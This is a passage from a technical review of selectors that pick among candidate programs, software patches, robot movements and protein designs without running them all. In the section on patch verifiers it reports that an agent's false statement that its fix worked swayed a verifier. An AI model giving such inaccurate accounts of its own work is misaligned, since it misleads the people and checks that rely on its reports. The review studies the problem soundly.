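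3. The imagined run comes from the same text, so it contains no information about how the real run will turn out beyond what the text already gives. The probability that the selector picks k and that k wins is therefore s_k × p_k.
4. Adding these up over the candidates gives the selector's accuracy, s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_Kp_K. This is a weighted average of the candidates' chances of winning.
5. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member. A direct rule that always picks the candidate with the largest p_k reaches that maximum.
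6. Since this holds for every task, it also holds on average over tasks.

For example, suppose that, given the text of two programs, one has a 70% chance of winning and the other 30%. A selector that simulates both runs and picks the likelier winner 80% of the time has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. Always picking the likelier winner gives 70%. The same proof works for the value of the choice, with expected scores in place of the chances of winning.

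Only new evidence can raise this ceiling, not more simulated runs, longer reasoning or a bigger model. The dataset report in the experiments above was new evidence because it contained facts about the data that were not in the programs.

### What the ceiling leaves open

The theorem sets the same ceiling for both approaches, because a direct selector also has only the text to go on. A world model that gave every possible result its correct probability, combined with a correct evaluator, would reach the ceiling, as would the best direct rule. Lee and colleagues also prove that for any selector of one type, there is one of the other type that makes each choice with the same probability. The theorem therefore can't show which approach comes closer to the ceiling in practice.

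An intermediate step may help real networks because their size and training are limited. Writing out the partial products of 47 × 86 adds no evidence about the answer, but most people need to do it to get the answer right. Lee and colleagues accept that reasoning can help a network in this way and treat the size of the benefit as an empirical question.

Results so far disagree on how much reasoning helps. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.4 points in the experiments above. When Lee and colleagues tested the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on pairs from the same corpus, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose only from 52.8% to 53.1%. This small gain doesn't follow from their theorem, although they describe it as the pattern the theorem predicts. Their trained selector was right for more than 70% of pairs of unseen programs, so the highest achievable accuracy on these tasks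 is probably well above 53%. A model that far below it could gain a lot from reasoning without any new evidence.

Direct selectors trained on recorded winners also have a guarantee. If the average training loss, again −ln of the probability given to the real winner, is ε above the lowest possible loss, the selector's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ceiling. An excess of 0.02 guarantees only that the selector is within 20 points of the ceiling, and a guarantee of one point requires an excess of 0.00005. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real programs. The bound therefore shows that lowering the loss raises the guaranteed accuracy, but it gives little assurance about any particular selector.

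### A good prediction of the log and a bad choice

The stronger argument against prediction concerns what the model learns. A world model for programs usually learns to reproduce whole execution logs, most of which have little to do with the final score. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which such a model always picks the worse program.

Suppose the log of each program has eleven yes-or-no entries. One records whether the program succeeded, and the other ten record details that don't matter for the choice. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each of the ten details is "yes" 10% of the time for A and 90% of the time for B. The model is very simple and can use only one rate per program, which it applies to all eleven entries. Fitting it to the logs sets that rate to the average over the entries:

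A: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 ≈ 0.16

B: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.85

| Entry in the log | True rate, A | Fitted rate, A | True rate, B | Fitted rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Each of the ten details | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The model is close to the truth on ten of the eleven entries but badly wrong on success, the entry that matters for the choice. It always picks B, which succeeds 50 percentage points less often than A. With these rates, even one irrelevant entry would produce the wrong choice, because the fitted rates would be 0.45 for A and 0.60 for B. If the same simple model had learned only from the success entry, it would have recovered the true rates of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B and picked A.

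The failure depends on the model having to use one rate for every entry. A model with a separate rate for each entry would learn the right success rates from the same logs. Large networks aren't restricted to one rate, but their capacity is limited and their training loss includes every token of the log. The example proves that this kind of failure is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens in real systems.

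This problem was already known in reinforcement learning, where Lambert and colleagues named it *objective mismatch* in 2020. A model is trained to make the recorded data likely, but its user wants good decisions, and either can improve without the other. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which web agents were less successful with predictions of the full next page than with no predictions.

One remedy is to keep the world model but require it to be accurate only where the values used for planning depend on it. Grimm and colleagues proposed this principle, called *value equivalence*, in 2020. In the example, a model with the right success rates would be as good for choosing as a perfect one, even if its rates for the ten details were badly wrong. MuZero fits this principle, and so does the web model in the previous section that learned from the differences between pages. A designer can therefore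 take a middle course between predicting everything and predicting nothing, by training a model to predict just the parts of the outcome that affect the decision.

### ForeCritic

Lee and colleagues put their argument into practice with ForeCritic, which they trained on 5,000 pairs of programs from the corpus of Zheng and colleagues. It takes the task, the dataset report and both programs as input and returns the probability that each program wins, without writing any text. They started from Kev-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model built for choosing among options, and trained it for about four hours on eight graphics processors.

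On 12,438 held-out pairs, ForeCritic was right 79.4% of the time, against 54.5% for Kev-9B before the training. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no training on the outcomes of these experiments, was right 61.5% of the time on the full corpus. These results show that learning from recorded outcomes helps, but they don't show that skipping the prediction does, because the study did not include a model trained on the same outcomes to predict the run first and then choose.

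Training on outcomes also doesn't guarantee a good selector. ForeCritic was right for 79.9% of 9,879 pairs, but an earlier version, with a different training recipe and a different split of the data, was right for only 60.8% of the same pairs.

The held-out pairs were new, but most of the programs in them were not. The accuracy by number of familiar programs was as follows, where the first two rows follow from the totals that Lee and colleagues report:

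| Programs in the pair that also appeared in training | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,442 | 81.5% |
| One | 5,495 | 77.7% |
| Neither | 501 | 71.5% |

The 5,000 training pairs draw on at most 895 programs, so each program in them appears at least eleven times on average. A selector could learn that a certain program usually wins and then favour it in new pairs without learning what makes it good. When new pairs reuse the training programs, ForeCritic has in effect learned from trials of the programs it is choosing between. Its 71.5% on pairs of new programs is therefore the fairest measure of choosing without trying. With only 501 of these pairs, sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. Kev-9B also did worse on these pairs, at 48.1%, so they may be harder, and memory may not explain all of ForeCritic's drop.

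All 26 tasks also appeared in training, so ForeCritic may have learned which methods work on each dataset. That knowledge would not help it with a new dataset. It could explain why removing the dataset report lowered ForeCritic's accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 4.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Lee and colleagues compared ForeCritic with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (with its reasoning turned off) on 48 programs that ForeAgent had written for ten tasks in MLE-Dojo, another environment for machine-learning agents. Nine of these tasks were new to ForeCritic. Each model judged 91 pairs of programs twice, once in each order. ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of its judgements and DeepSeek in 63.7%, but the sample is too small to establish that the difference is real. ForeCritic also changed its choice for 22 of the 91 pairs when the order changed, so its judgement partly depended on something that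 has no bearing on quality. Still, this test is the best evidence that what ForeCritic learned carries over to new tasks.

ForeCritic also learned only which program won, not by how much, so its accuracy doesn't guarantee high value.

### Results inside three agents

Lee and colleagues also put ForeCritic into three agents and ran each once on ten MLE-Dojo tasks. AIDE and ML-Master normally run every program they write. With ForeCritic, they ran only the program they finally submitted, with up to two repairs if it failed. In ForeAgent, ForeCritic replaced the language model that compares the drafts. As a control, they repeated the runs with Jev, another fast model for choosing among options, which was right for only 56.0% of the held-out pairs:

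| Agent | Mean score: original | Jev | ForeCritic | Mean minutes per task: original | Jev | ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 53 | 12 | 12 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 62 | 14 | 8 |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 69 | 35 | 15 |

In AIDE, a selector saves time by skipping runs, so a poor selector saves as much time as a good one. Any benefit from accuracy would appear in the scores, which fell with Jev in all three agents and stayed about the same or rose with ForeCritic.

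The scores are hard to interpret, however. Each is an average over ten tasks with different metrics, and on three of them a lower number is better, so a worse result on those raises the average. Each task was also run only once, so luck could account for some of the differences, and Lee and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. The time savings are large enough to be convincing, but the claim that quality did not suffer needs more runs and a common scale.

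### Predicting the log in order to fix the program

A predicted error message could help an agent repair a program before running it, whereas a 30% chance of beating another program doesn't identify what is wrong. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model for this purpose. It reads a program, a summary of the data, the list of installed software and the time limit, and predicts the type of error, if any, then the terminal output, the validation score and whether the program writes a submission file.

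The training data came from 497,056 program executions on 17 MLE-bench tasks. Crashes matter a lot here because 52% of those programs crashed, and another 7% ran out of time. ForeCritic's training pairs, however, included only programs that had finished.

Ko and colleagues tested the model on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks. Another language model judged whether the predicted output would lead an agent to the same repair, or report about the same result, as the real output:

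| Method | Terminal output matches | Type of error correct | Validation score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Copying the record of the most similar training program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |

The copying method could match more than half the validation scores without any understanding of the program, which shows how much of the success comes from knowing the tasks. Copying did much worse on the terminal output, since changing one line can produce a different error, so MLE-World must have learned something about how code leads to results. MLE-World recognized every syntax error, but matched the output of only 46% of the programs that timed out or were interrupted. On three tasks left out of its training, it matched 53.3% of terminal outputs, against 42.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

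Ko and colleagues then used the predictions to guide AIDE. In *sequential revision*, the agent writes a program, reads the predicted output, and uses it to repair or improve the program. After four versions, it keeps the one with the best predicted score. In *fusion*, the agent writes four programs separately and then combines their ideas into a new one. In *pairwise judging*, a language model compares the four programs in a knockout tournament.

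To find out whether the predicted output itself was useful, they started each method from the same 150 points in earlier searches, with and without that output. The figures are average percentiles on the human leaderboard:

| Method | Without predicted output | With predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Sequential revision | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| Fusion | 14.0 | 20.6 |

The two methods that write new programs gained more than the one that only chooses among candidates. This fits the idea that a predicted log is most useful for revision, though each gain is a single average over tasks of very different difficulty.

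The ceiling theorem doesn't rule out such a gain, because it compares selectors on a fixed set of candidates, and revision changes the set. A perfect programmer could have written the improved version straight away from the same information, but a limited model may need a predicted error to notice the fault.

However, part of the gain may come from the predicting model's training data. That model had learned from about half a million earlier runs on the same tasks, while the agent without predicted output had much less access to that experience. A direct selector trained on those runs could also have passed some of that experience on to the agent. The improvement in pairwise judging from 13.0 to 15.4 therefore doesn't show that a predicted log is better than a direct score based on the same experience.

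In full 12-hour searches, plain AIDE reached an average percentile of 45.4. Sequential revision reached 51.3, a gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 4.1. Picking the program with the best predicted score, plus a bonus for uncertain predictions, reached 52.1, a gain of 6.7 points with a standard error of 2.5. The highest average was 55.4, for sequential revision with a confidence threshold that let the agent skip some real runs. These results are fairly good evidence that guidance from MLE-World helps, but they are too noisy to show which way of using the predictions is best.

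Ko and colleagues also report an experiment that bears on objective mismatch. They trained two versions of their model on the same 49,791 programs. The score-only version predicted just the validation score and whether the program writes a submission file, while the full version also predicted the terminal output and type of error. The full version gave a score for 89.5% of the programs that had one, compared with 77.0% for the score-only version. When the versions gave a score, it was within 10% of the real one in 89.0% of cases for the full version and 90.0% for the score-only version.

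Learning to predict the log therefore did little or no harm to the accuracy of the predicted score here, unlike in the constructed example. But a tolerance of 10% is too coarse to show whether it harms the choice between candidates. If two programs have true scores of 0.91 and 0.93, a model can rank them in the wrong order and still be within 10% on both.

### What a matched comparison would need

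ForeCritic and MLE-World differ in whether they predict the run, but also in almost everything else. ForeCritic has more than twice as many parameters, but it was trained on at most 895 programs, compared with nearly half a million for MLE-World. ForeCritic's training labels came from hidden test scores, while MLE-World predicts the validation score that a program prints. In the corpus of Zheng and colleagues, the program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. Even perfect predictions of validation scores would therefore lead to the wrong choice in more than a quarter of those pairs.

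Lee and colleagues name a comparison of training signals at equal scale as something they would have liked to include. It would start from one set of executed programs, including those that crashed, with a full log and a test score for each one that finished. From the same base model and with the same amount of training, researchers would then build at least three selectors:

- one that learns only which program wins;
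- one that learns each program's test score;
- one that learns to predict the log and then uses it to name the winner.

The test would be fairer if the last selector were trained on its final choice as well as on the text of the log, since otherwise objective mismatch could put it at a disadvantage. Writing out a log also takes longer than returning a probability, so all three selectors should have the same amount of computation for each choice, or the researchers should report accuracy at several amounts.

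The test should use tasks that none of the selectors were trained on. If only the pairing of programs is new, the test measures memory as well as judgement. Even when a program is new, a selector trained on the same task can rely on what usually works for that task. The baselines should include a method that copies the recorded result of the most similar program.

Selection and revision also need separate tests. For selection, all three would choose from the same fixed candidates. For revision, each agent would have the same total time, and an agent with a fast direct selector could use the time it saves for real runs, which also produce error messages that are always genuine. If predicted logs still led to better programs, that would be good evidence for predicting the outcome.

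To detect a difference reliably, such a test would need many more tasks than the 17 that Ko and colleagues used. With three runs on each task, the gains they measured over plain AIDE had standard errors of 2.5 to 4.1 percentile points. Their five methods without a confidence threshold differed from each other by at most 5 points, and the difference between predicting and judging could easily be of similar size.

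## How do the choices compare with what happens when candidates are run?

Researchers have also checked selectors against real results in software repair, robotics and protein design. The fields differ in how much researchers learn about the candidates a selector rejects. In software repair, they can run the tests on every patch and work out what perfect selection would have achieved. In robotics, the robot executes one action, and the scene changes before it can try another. In protein design, laboratories test many candidates at once, but usually not the ones a filter has already removed.

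### How a verifier reads a patch

Most of the work on patches uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. An agent receives the issue and the project's code and returns a patch. The benchmark then runs tests the agent has not seen. The patch resolves the issue if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

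An early verifier for this task comes from Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. It works as follows:

1. The verifier reads the issue, the full record of the agent's run and the resulting patch. The record alternates between the agent's actions, such as commands and edits, and what came back, such as file contents and error messages.
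2. It predicts whether the next token is "YES" (the agent solved the issue) or "NO".
3. The score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)). If "YES" has a probability of 0.30 and "NO" 0.10, the score is 0.75.
4. The system submits the patch from the run with the highest score.

The verifier runs nothing itself, but it has the record of the agent's work on the issue, which usually includes output from scripts and some of the project's existing tests. This gives it evidence from partial trials of each candidate, though none from the hidden tests. ForeCritic has no such evidence because it reads programs that have not been run.

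Pan and colleagues trained the verifier on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed runs from projects outside the benchmark. Some came from the agent whose patches it would later judge, and the rest from GPT-4o and Claude. This mixture worked best, with 27% of issues resolved when the verifier chose among eight candidates. A verifier trained only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at about 22%. This fits the earlier finding that a verifier learns to recognize the mistakes of the generators whose outputs it was trained on.

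With 16 candidates per issue, the best version raised the share of resolved issues from 20.6% to 32.0%. Perfect selection would have reached 42.8%. Current agents resolve a much larger share in a single run, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Learned verifiers against tests

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared a learned verifier of the same type with tests that a second agent wrote for each issue. They drew 26 candidates per issue from one agent, so both methods chose from the same pools:

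| Selector | Candidates | Single run | Selected patch | Perfect selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, learned verifier | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| Jain and colleagues, learned verifier | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
| Jain and colleagues, generated tests | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
| Jain and colleagues, both | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |

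Recovery is again the share of the available gain that the selector captures. The single run stands in for a random choice, but only approximately, because both teams drew the first candidate with less randomness than the others. The older verifier chose among fewer candidates from a weaker agent, so its 51% in the first row doesn't mean that it was better than the newer one.

The learned verifier and the tests did about equally well, but for different reasons. The testing agent writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the system runs every patch against them, so the result depends on what the code does. The system first discards patches that break more of the project's existing tests than the others do, then counts how many generated tests each remaining patch passes. Many patches get the same count. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the top-ranked correct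 patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests passed on the old code, so they had not reproduced the bug, and others had bugs of their own and failed on the correct fix. In a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed on incorrect patches and failed on correct ones.

The verifier seldom has ties, because its score can take any value between 0 and 1. Its weakness is that the record includes the agent's own comments on its work. In one failed run, Jain and colleagues found that the passages that influenced the verifier most included the agent's statement that its fix worked. When they trained a verifier on the patches alone, the share of resolved issues fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's comments instead of the code. That may be so, but the record also contains the output of the agent's scripts and tests, and losing that evidence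 could explain some of the fall.

An agent's false claim of success can't change a test result, and a test that every patch passes doesn't stop the verifier from telling the patches apart. This is why combining them helped so much. The combined score is the number of tests passed plus the verifier's score. Since the verifier's score is never more than 1, it mostly settles ties:

| Patch | Tests passed | Verifier's score | Combined |
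|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 0.55 | 7.55 |
| Y | 7 | 0.80 | 7.80 |
| Z | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 |

In this invented example, the verifier alone would pick Z, and the tests alone would leave X and Y tied. Using both selects Y. Jain and colleagues also compare only the patches that the verifier ranks highest, which raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because fewer wrong patches remain for bad tests to favor.

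Writing more tests was also a better use of computation than writing more patches. With 16 candidates, the combination resolved 47.6% of issues. Five more candidates raised this to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%. A round of test writing usually takes much less computation than generating another patch.

### A simulated test report

A model that predicts test results might provide some of the benefit of running the tests. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on real test results. It reads a patch, reasons about what the tests would do, and writes a test report that ends with a verdict of 0 or 1. The system generates three reports for each candidate and averages their verdicts.

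With eight candidates per issue, selection by simulated report raised the share of resolved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same task, the verifier from R2E-Gym reached 59.4% and one built for OpenHands, another software agent, reached 59.6%. Taken at face value, these results would be strong evidence that predicting a candidate's outcome works better than scoring the candidate directly.

The comparison is unfair, however, because the simulator's prompt includes the correct fix for the issue, the hidden tests, and a summary of the bug written by a model that was also given the fix. The prompt tells the simulator to check whether the agent's patch does the same thing as the correct one. The older verifiers are given only the issue and the agent's work. The 68.2% is therefore closer to a measure of how well a model can grade patches when it has the correct fix. An open issue has no known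 fix, so a developer could not use this selector the way the experiment did.

Even with the reference patch to compare against, the smaller version of the simulator matched the real test results only 75.4% of the time. GLM-4.7, a general model prompted without special training, matched them 76.8% of the time. The comparison is not trivial, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be right, or look much like it and break something elsewhere.

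A selector may choose better if it reasons before giving its verdict. In a smaller training run, a simulator that wrote out its reasoning before its report agreed with the real tests 71.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for one that wrote the report directly. Both had the same inputs, so the reasoning must have helped the model use them.

### Reading the agent's internal states

Learned patch verifiers can take a lot of compute. For 16 candidates from DeepSWE-Preview, an open software agent, the usual sequence of verifier and tests uses over a million tokens per issue, mostly to reread long records. Writing the candidates took roughly 850,000.

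Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, avoid the second reading by using the agent's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes each token. The agent has already computed them, so the system only has to save them. The method has four steps:

1. During the agent's training, store hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed runs, with separate entries for the agent's reasoning, its observations and its tool calls.
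2. At each step of a new run, find the nearest stored state from a success and the nearest from a failure. Subtract the distance to the success from the distance to the failure, so that a positive result means the run looks more like a success.
3. Average these results over the run, giving later steps more weight, and rank the candidates for the same issue on reasoning, observations and tool calls. Each candidate keeps its worst rank of the three.
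4. Average that rank with the one from a small trained scorer, which also reads hidden states, and keep the better half of the candidates.

After LatentSift narrows the set of candidates, the project's tests and generated tests filter the remaining ones, and an ordinary verifier picks from those left. With DeepSWE-Preview, this sequence resolved 60.06% of issues, compared with 59.26% when an ordinary verifier also did the first step, a difference of about four issues in 500. The main gain was in computation, as total verification fell from about 1,035,000 tokens per issue to 392,000.

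To measure the filter without the later trials, Han, Jin and colleagues took the issues for which at least one of the 16 candidates was correct, and checked how often a correct one was still there after the filter had removed half:

| Filter | A correct patch survives |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 97.7% |
| Learned verifier | 97.4% |
| Fewest steps in the run | 95.3% |
| Random | 93.2% |

A random filter does well because many pools contain several correct patches, and the filter needs to keep only one. LatentSift still cut the losses by about two thirds. On a different agent, keeping the runs with the fewest steps worked about as well as using hidden states. The step-count filter kept a correct patch in 92.4% of cases, against 92.1% for hidden states, and the final results were 47.6% and 47.7% respectively. An agent that can't find the bug tends to keep going, so run length may contain much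 of the same information as the more elaborate scores.

In one case from the same experiments, a verifier built for a different agent gave better results than the agent's own. On patches by the R2E-Gym agent, the sequence resolved 49.7% of issues with the verifier built for DeepSWE and 46.6% with the R2E-Gym agent's own verifier.

### When the judge gathers evidence

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge that only reads the record of a run can give competing candidates nearly the same score. The study used five recorded runs for each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and none did on three, so a selector could make a difference only on the other 36. On those, a judge called LLM-as-a-Verifier gave 139 of the 180 runs a score between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the best and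 second-best scores was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02. A slight change in the wording of a record could reverse many of these choices, although small gaps are harmless if they are reliable.

Their alternative gives the judge tools. One model breaks the agent's work into claims that can be true or false. Another lists requirements from the task alone, without seeing the agent's account of its work, so that the agent can't persuade the judge to accept an easier standard. Other models then propose a check for each requirement, carry it out and review the result. A fixed rule turns the results into one of five verdicts, ranging from "verified" to "refuted".

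This system got credit on 30 of the 36 tasks, while the judge that only read the record got credit on 24 with the same underlying model. A version of that judge with a different model and finer scores was earlier reported to get credit on about 28. The rule for credit also favours the new system, because a selector gets credit even if its top-ranked passing run ties with a failing one. A judge that tied all five runs would get credit on every task. Five verdicts produce ties more easily than a continuous score does, so some of the lead may disappear when the system has to submit a single run.

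The new system also tries candidates at two points instead of only judging them. The released data contained only records, so Sun, Chen and colleagues executed each candidate again, replaying its commands to rebuild the files it had left behind. The judge's checks may then run the finished program on new inputs, which counts as a trial, although just opening one of its files would not.

In one of the checks, the task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. The judge ran one candidate on 4,083 matrices and found one matrix for which its answer broke the condition stated in the task. The benchmark had given this program full marks because its correctness tests used only one matrix of each size. The official result, which these comparisons treat as the true outcome, was therefore itself based on too few trials.

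Gathering evidence also introduced new errors. On two of the six tasks the judge missed, it approved a failing run because its checks relied on files the agent had produced. On two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only run that passed. On the last two, it could not run the decisive check.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the next short movement. According to *VeriSpace* (2026), the usual way to add a selector is to apply best-of-N to each movement, with a verifier scoring the candidates from the images and the instruction. The candidates often differ only slightly, perhaps in where the gripper closes, so the verifier has to measure positions accurately as well as interpret the task.

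An early example, *RoboMonkey* (2025), saves time by sampling only five movements from the robot's model. It fits a bell curve to their positions and rotations, takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should open or close, and draws 16 candidates from the result. A language model trained to judge images and movements then picks one. The experiments compared this method with V-GPS, which scores movements with a value function. On the real robot, V-GPS chose randomly among ten samples, with higher-valued movements more likely to be chosen. The temperature was set to 1, which gives movements nearly equal chances if their values are close together, so this may be an unfavourable test of V-GPS.

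The training labels for such verifiers are easy to collect but imprecise. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran the robot's model 100 times on each task and labelled every movement by whether the whole run succeeded. A good grasp gets a bad label if the robot drops the object later. Outcome reward models in mathematics have the same problem. With enough runs, good movements should still appear in successful runs more often than bad ones.

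*DiVeR* (2026) gives more weight in training to the examples that matter most for the decision. Its test used a Franka arm, four tasks and 16 candidates at each choice:

| Selection | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None (one sampled movement) | 58.3% |
| Verifier trained with equal weights | 65.6% |
| Verifier trained with decision weights | 71.9% |

The first row also shows the success rate of a random choice, provided the 16 candidates come from the same model as the single one. The percentages are consistent with 56, 63 and 69 successes in 96 trials. If there were 96 trials, the better verifier's gain over no selection is about twice the standard error, which is reasonable evidence that selection helps. The gap between the two verifiers is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In simulation, where trials are easy to run, the better verifier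 raised the success rate on a set of kitchen tasks by 5.9 percentage points with one robot model and 11.6 with another.

Nobody knows what perfect selection would have achieved on the real arm. To find out, someone would have to try all 16 movements at every choice in every run, putting every object back in its exact starting position between tries. A simulator can be reset, so it could supply that figure, but only for the simulated robot.

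*Verify2Act* (2026) avoids part of this problem by selecting whole plans instead of movements. The task is to stack and sort coloured blocks with a small robot arm. A language model proposes plans, a latent world model helps to check them, and the arm carries out the chosen plan with a few fixed skills, such as putting one block on another. The researchers rated each plan separately from its execution, by whether it would have reached the goal if every skill had worked. They also simulated every valid plan for each of 42 real scenes. This gives a standard for perfect selection, which a random pick would match only about 6% of the time.

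Scoring plans separately from their execution is important because a good plan can fail when the robot carries it out. All the methods compared used the same skills, but the share of individual skills that succeeded ranged from 61.5% to 82.5% across methods. If the steps fail independently, a correct three-step plan would succeed 56% of the time at the higher rate and 23% at the lower one. Comparing selectors by task success alone could therefore reward or penalize them for luck in execution. Verification also took time. A planning call lasted 24 to 30 seconds for three of the methods and 3.4 seconds for the fastest. These times are acceptable for stacking blocks but far too slow for choosing each movement.

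### Filtering protein designs

A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as a receptor on a cell. Design programs can propose thousands of binders, and a laboratory then makes some of them and tests which ones attach. To decide which to make, designers usually run a structure predictor such as AlphaFold on each design together with its target. The predictor returns a likely shape and several confidence scores, and the designers keep the designs predicted with high confidence.

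These scores are less direct proxies than the scores for patches. A patch verifier learns from runs labelled as successes or failures. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold 3 learns from known structures, including those of proteins attached to each other, and its score measures confidence in the predicted shape. Designers hope that high confidence in how two proteins fit together means that they really do attach.

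There is now a lot of data for checking this hope. *Predicting experimental success in de novo binder design*, a meta-analysis that *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026) cites, covers 3,766 binders that laboratories had tested. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) examines antibodies, a type of binder that the immune system also makes. The table shows how many of the true binders each AlphaFold 3 score would keep if the threshold let through 10% of the designs that don't bind:

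| Score | Binders kept |
|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% |
| Confidence in how the two proteins fit together (pair-ipTM) | 15.4% |
| Expected error at the surface where they meet | 17.3% |
| Confidence in the antibody's own shape (pLDDT) | 27.9% |
| Perfect | 100% |

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 designs, of which 100 would bind, and each filter lets through 90 of the 900 failures. With pair-ipTM, the laboratory would test 105 designs and find 15 binders, a success rate of 14%. With pLDDT, it would test 118 and find 28, or 24%. Testing designs at random would give 10%. pLDDT more than doubles that rate, but it also rejects 72 of the 100 binders.

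Surprisingly, the score for the fit between the two proteins was a weaker guide to whether they attach than the score for the antibody's shape. This may be because many designs fail when the antibody doesn't fold as intended, which a predictor can recognize more easily than a weak attachment. Confidence in the antibody's shape may then be a good filter for bad antibodies but of little use for judging binding.

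A newer score, ipSAE, uses only the pairs of building blocks that face each other where the proteins meet. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) tests it and other scores on 5,045 designs in 46 groups, each with both binders and failures. On average, 29.9% of the designs in a group bound. The paper measures each ranking by its *average precision*: the share of designs that bound, from the top of the list down to each binder, averaged over all the binders. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets 0.299 on average over these groups.

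Accepting or rejecting designs also requires a threshold. To test whether a threshold carries over to a new group, the researchers fitted it on 45 groups and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each group. The median threshold for ipSAE was 0.301 with AlphaFold 2 and 0.504 with AlphaFold 3. A design that scores 0.4 would therefore pass with AlphaFold 2 and fail with AlphaFold 3. The study reports the score without setting a cutoff because the best cutoff depends on the data used to find it.

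All such tests need results for designs that the filter would have rejected. If a laboratory only makes designs with high confidence scores, it can't tell from its data how many binders the filter rejected. *ProtDBench* (2026) therefore uses an older collection of designs, made with a method based on physical energy and tested before anyone had filtered them with AlphaFold. Current design programs may fail in different ways, so a score that works on the older designs could work less well on new ones.

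### What made the stand-in better or worse

The figures from the three fields measure different things, so a recovery of 28% on patches can't be compared with a 14-point gain on a robot or a doubled yield in a laboratory. The conditions under which the selectors worked are easier to compare.

Patch verifiers have the richest input, a record that already contains real error messages and test output, and they did worse without the record. A robot's verifier has the scene and the proposed movement as input, but nothing that shows how the object will respond. A protein selector has only the design, the target and a prediction computed from them.

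The selectors also differ in their training labels. Patch verifiers learn from whether the whole patch worked, which is also what they must predict when choosing. Robot verifiers learn from whether a run succeeded, which is weak evidence about any one movement in it. A structure predictor can learn from known structures what attached proteins look like, but its training data has no examples labelled as failing to attach. This may be one reason why its confidence is such an imprecise guide to whether proteins attach.

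A selector can also do well because its task is easier. LatentSift only has to avoid discarding every correct patch, and when several are correct, even a random filter usually keeps at least one. Choosing the one patch to submit is much harder. A laboratory's task falls in between, because it tests dozens of designs and may need only one that binds. A score that finds a quarter of the binders can be enough for the laboratory, but a software agent using an equally good score would often submit the wrong patch.

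Robots choose again after every short movement, so a small advantage can add up over many choices. A robot can also sometimes recover from a poor choice, for example by reaching for a block a second time, but not if it has knocked the block off the table.

Finally, how easily candidates can be tested affects how much the choice depends on the selector alone. Tests on patches are easy enough to run on many candidates that the learned score can be used just to break ties, and the best result in R2E-Gym came from using it that way. A robot has no such easy test before it moves. In protein design, the laboratory tests only the designs that pass the filter, so a wrongly accepted design leads to one failed experiment, but nobody notices when the filter rejects a good one.

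## Why does the chosen candidate score higher than it deserves?

When a laboratory makes the design with the highest score, or an agent runs the program its selector picked, the result tends to be worse than the score suggested. This happens even if the selector's errors average zero over all the candidates. An error in a candidate's favour makes that candidate more likely to be picked, so the picked candidate's score tends to be too high.

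### A score made of quality and luck

In the simplest model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance σ². The error is also normal, with mean 0 and variance τ², and doesn't depend on quality. The winner's expected quality follows in three steps:

1. The scores have variance σ² + τ². The share h = σ² / (σ² + τ²) comes from real differences in quality, and the rest comes from error.
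2. Among candidates with score s, the average quality is h × s. A high score reflects both high quality and a lucky error, in proportion to their variances.
3. The same holds for the winner. The other scores determine whether it wins, but they contain no information about how much of its own score is luck.

The winner's expected quality is therefore its score, shrunk towards the mean by the factor h. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

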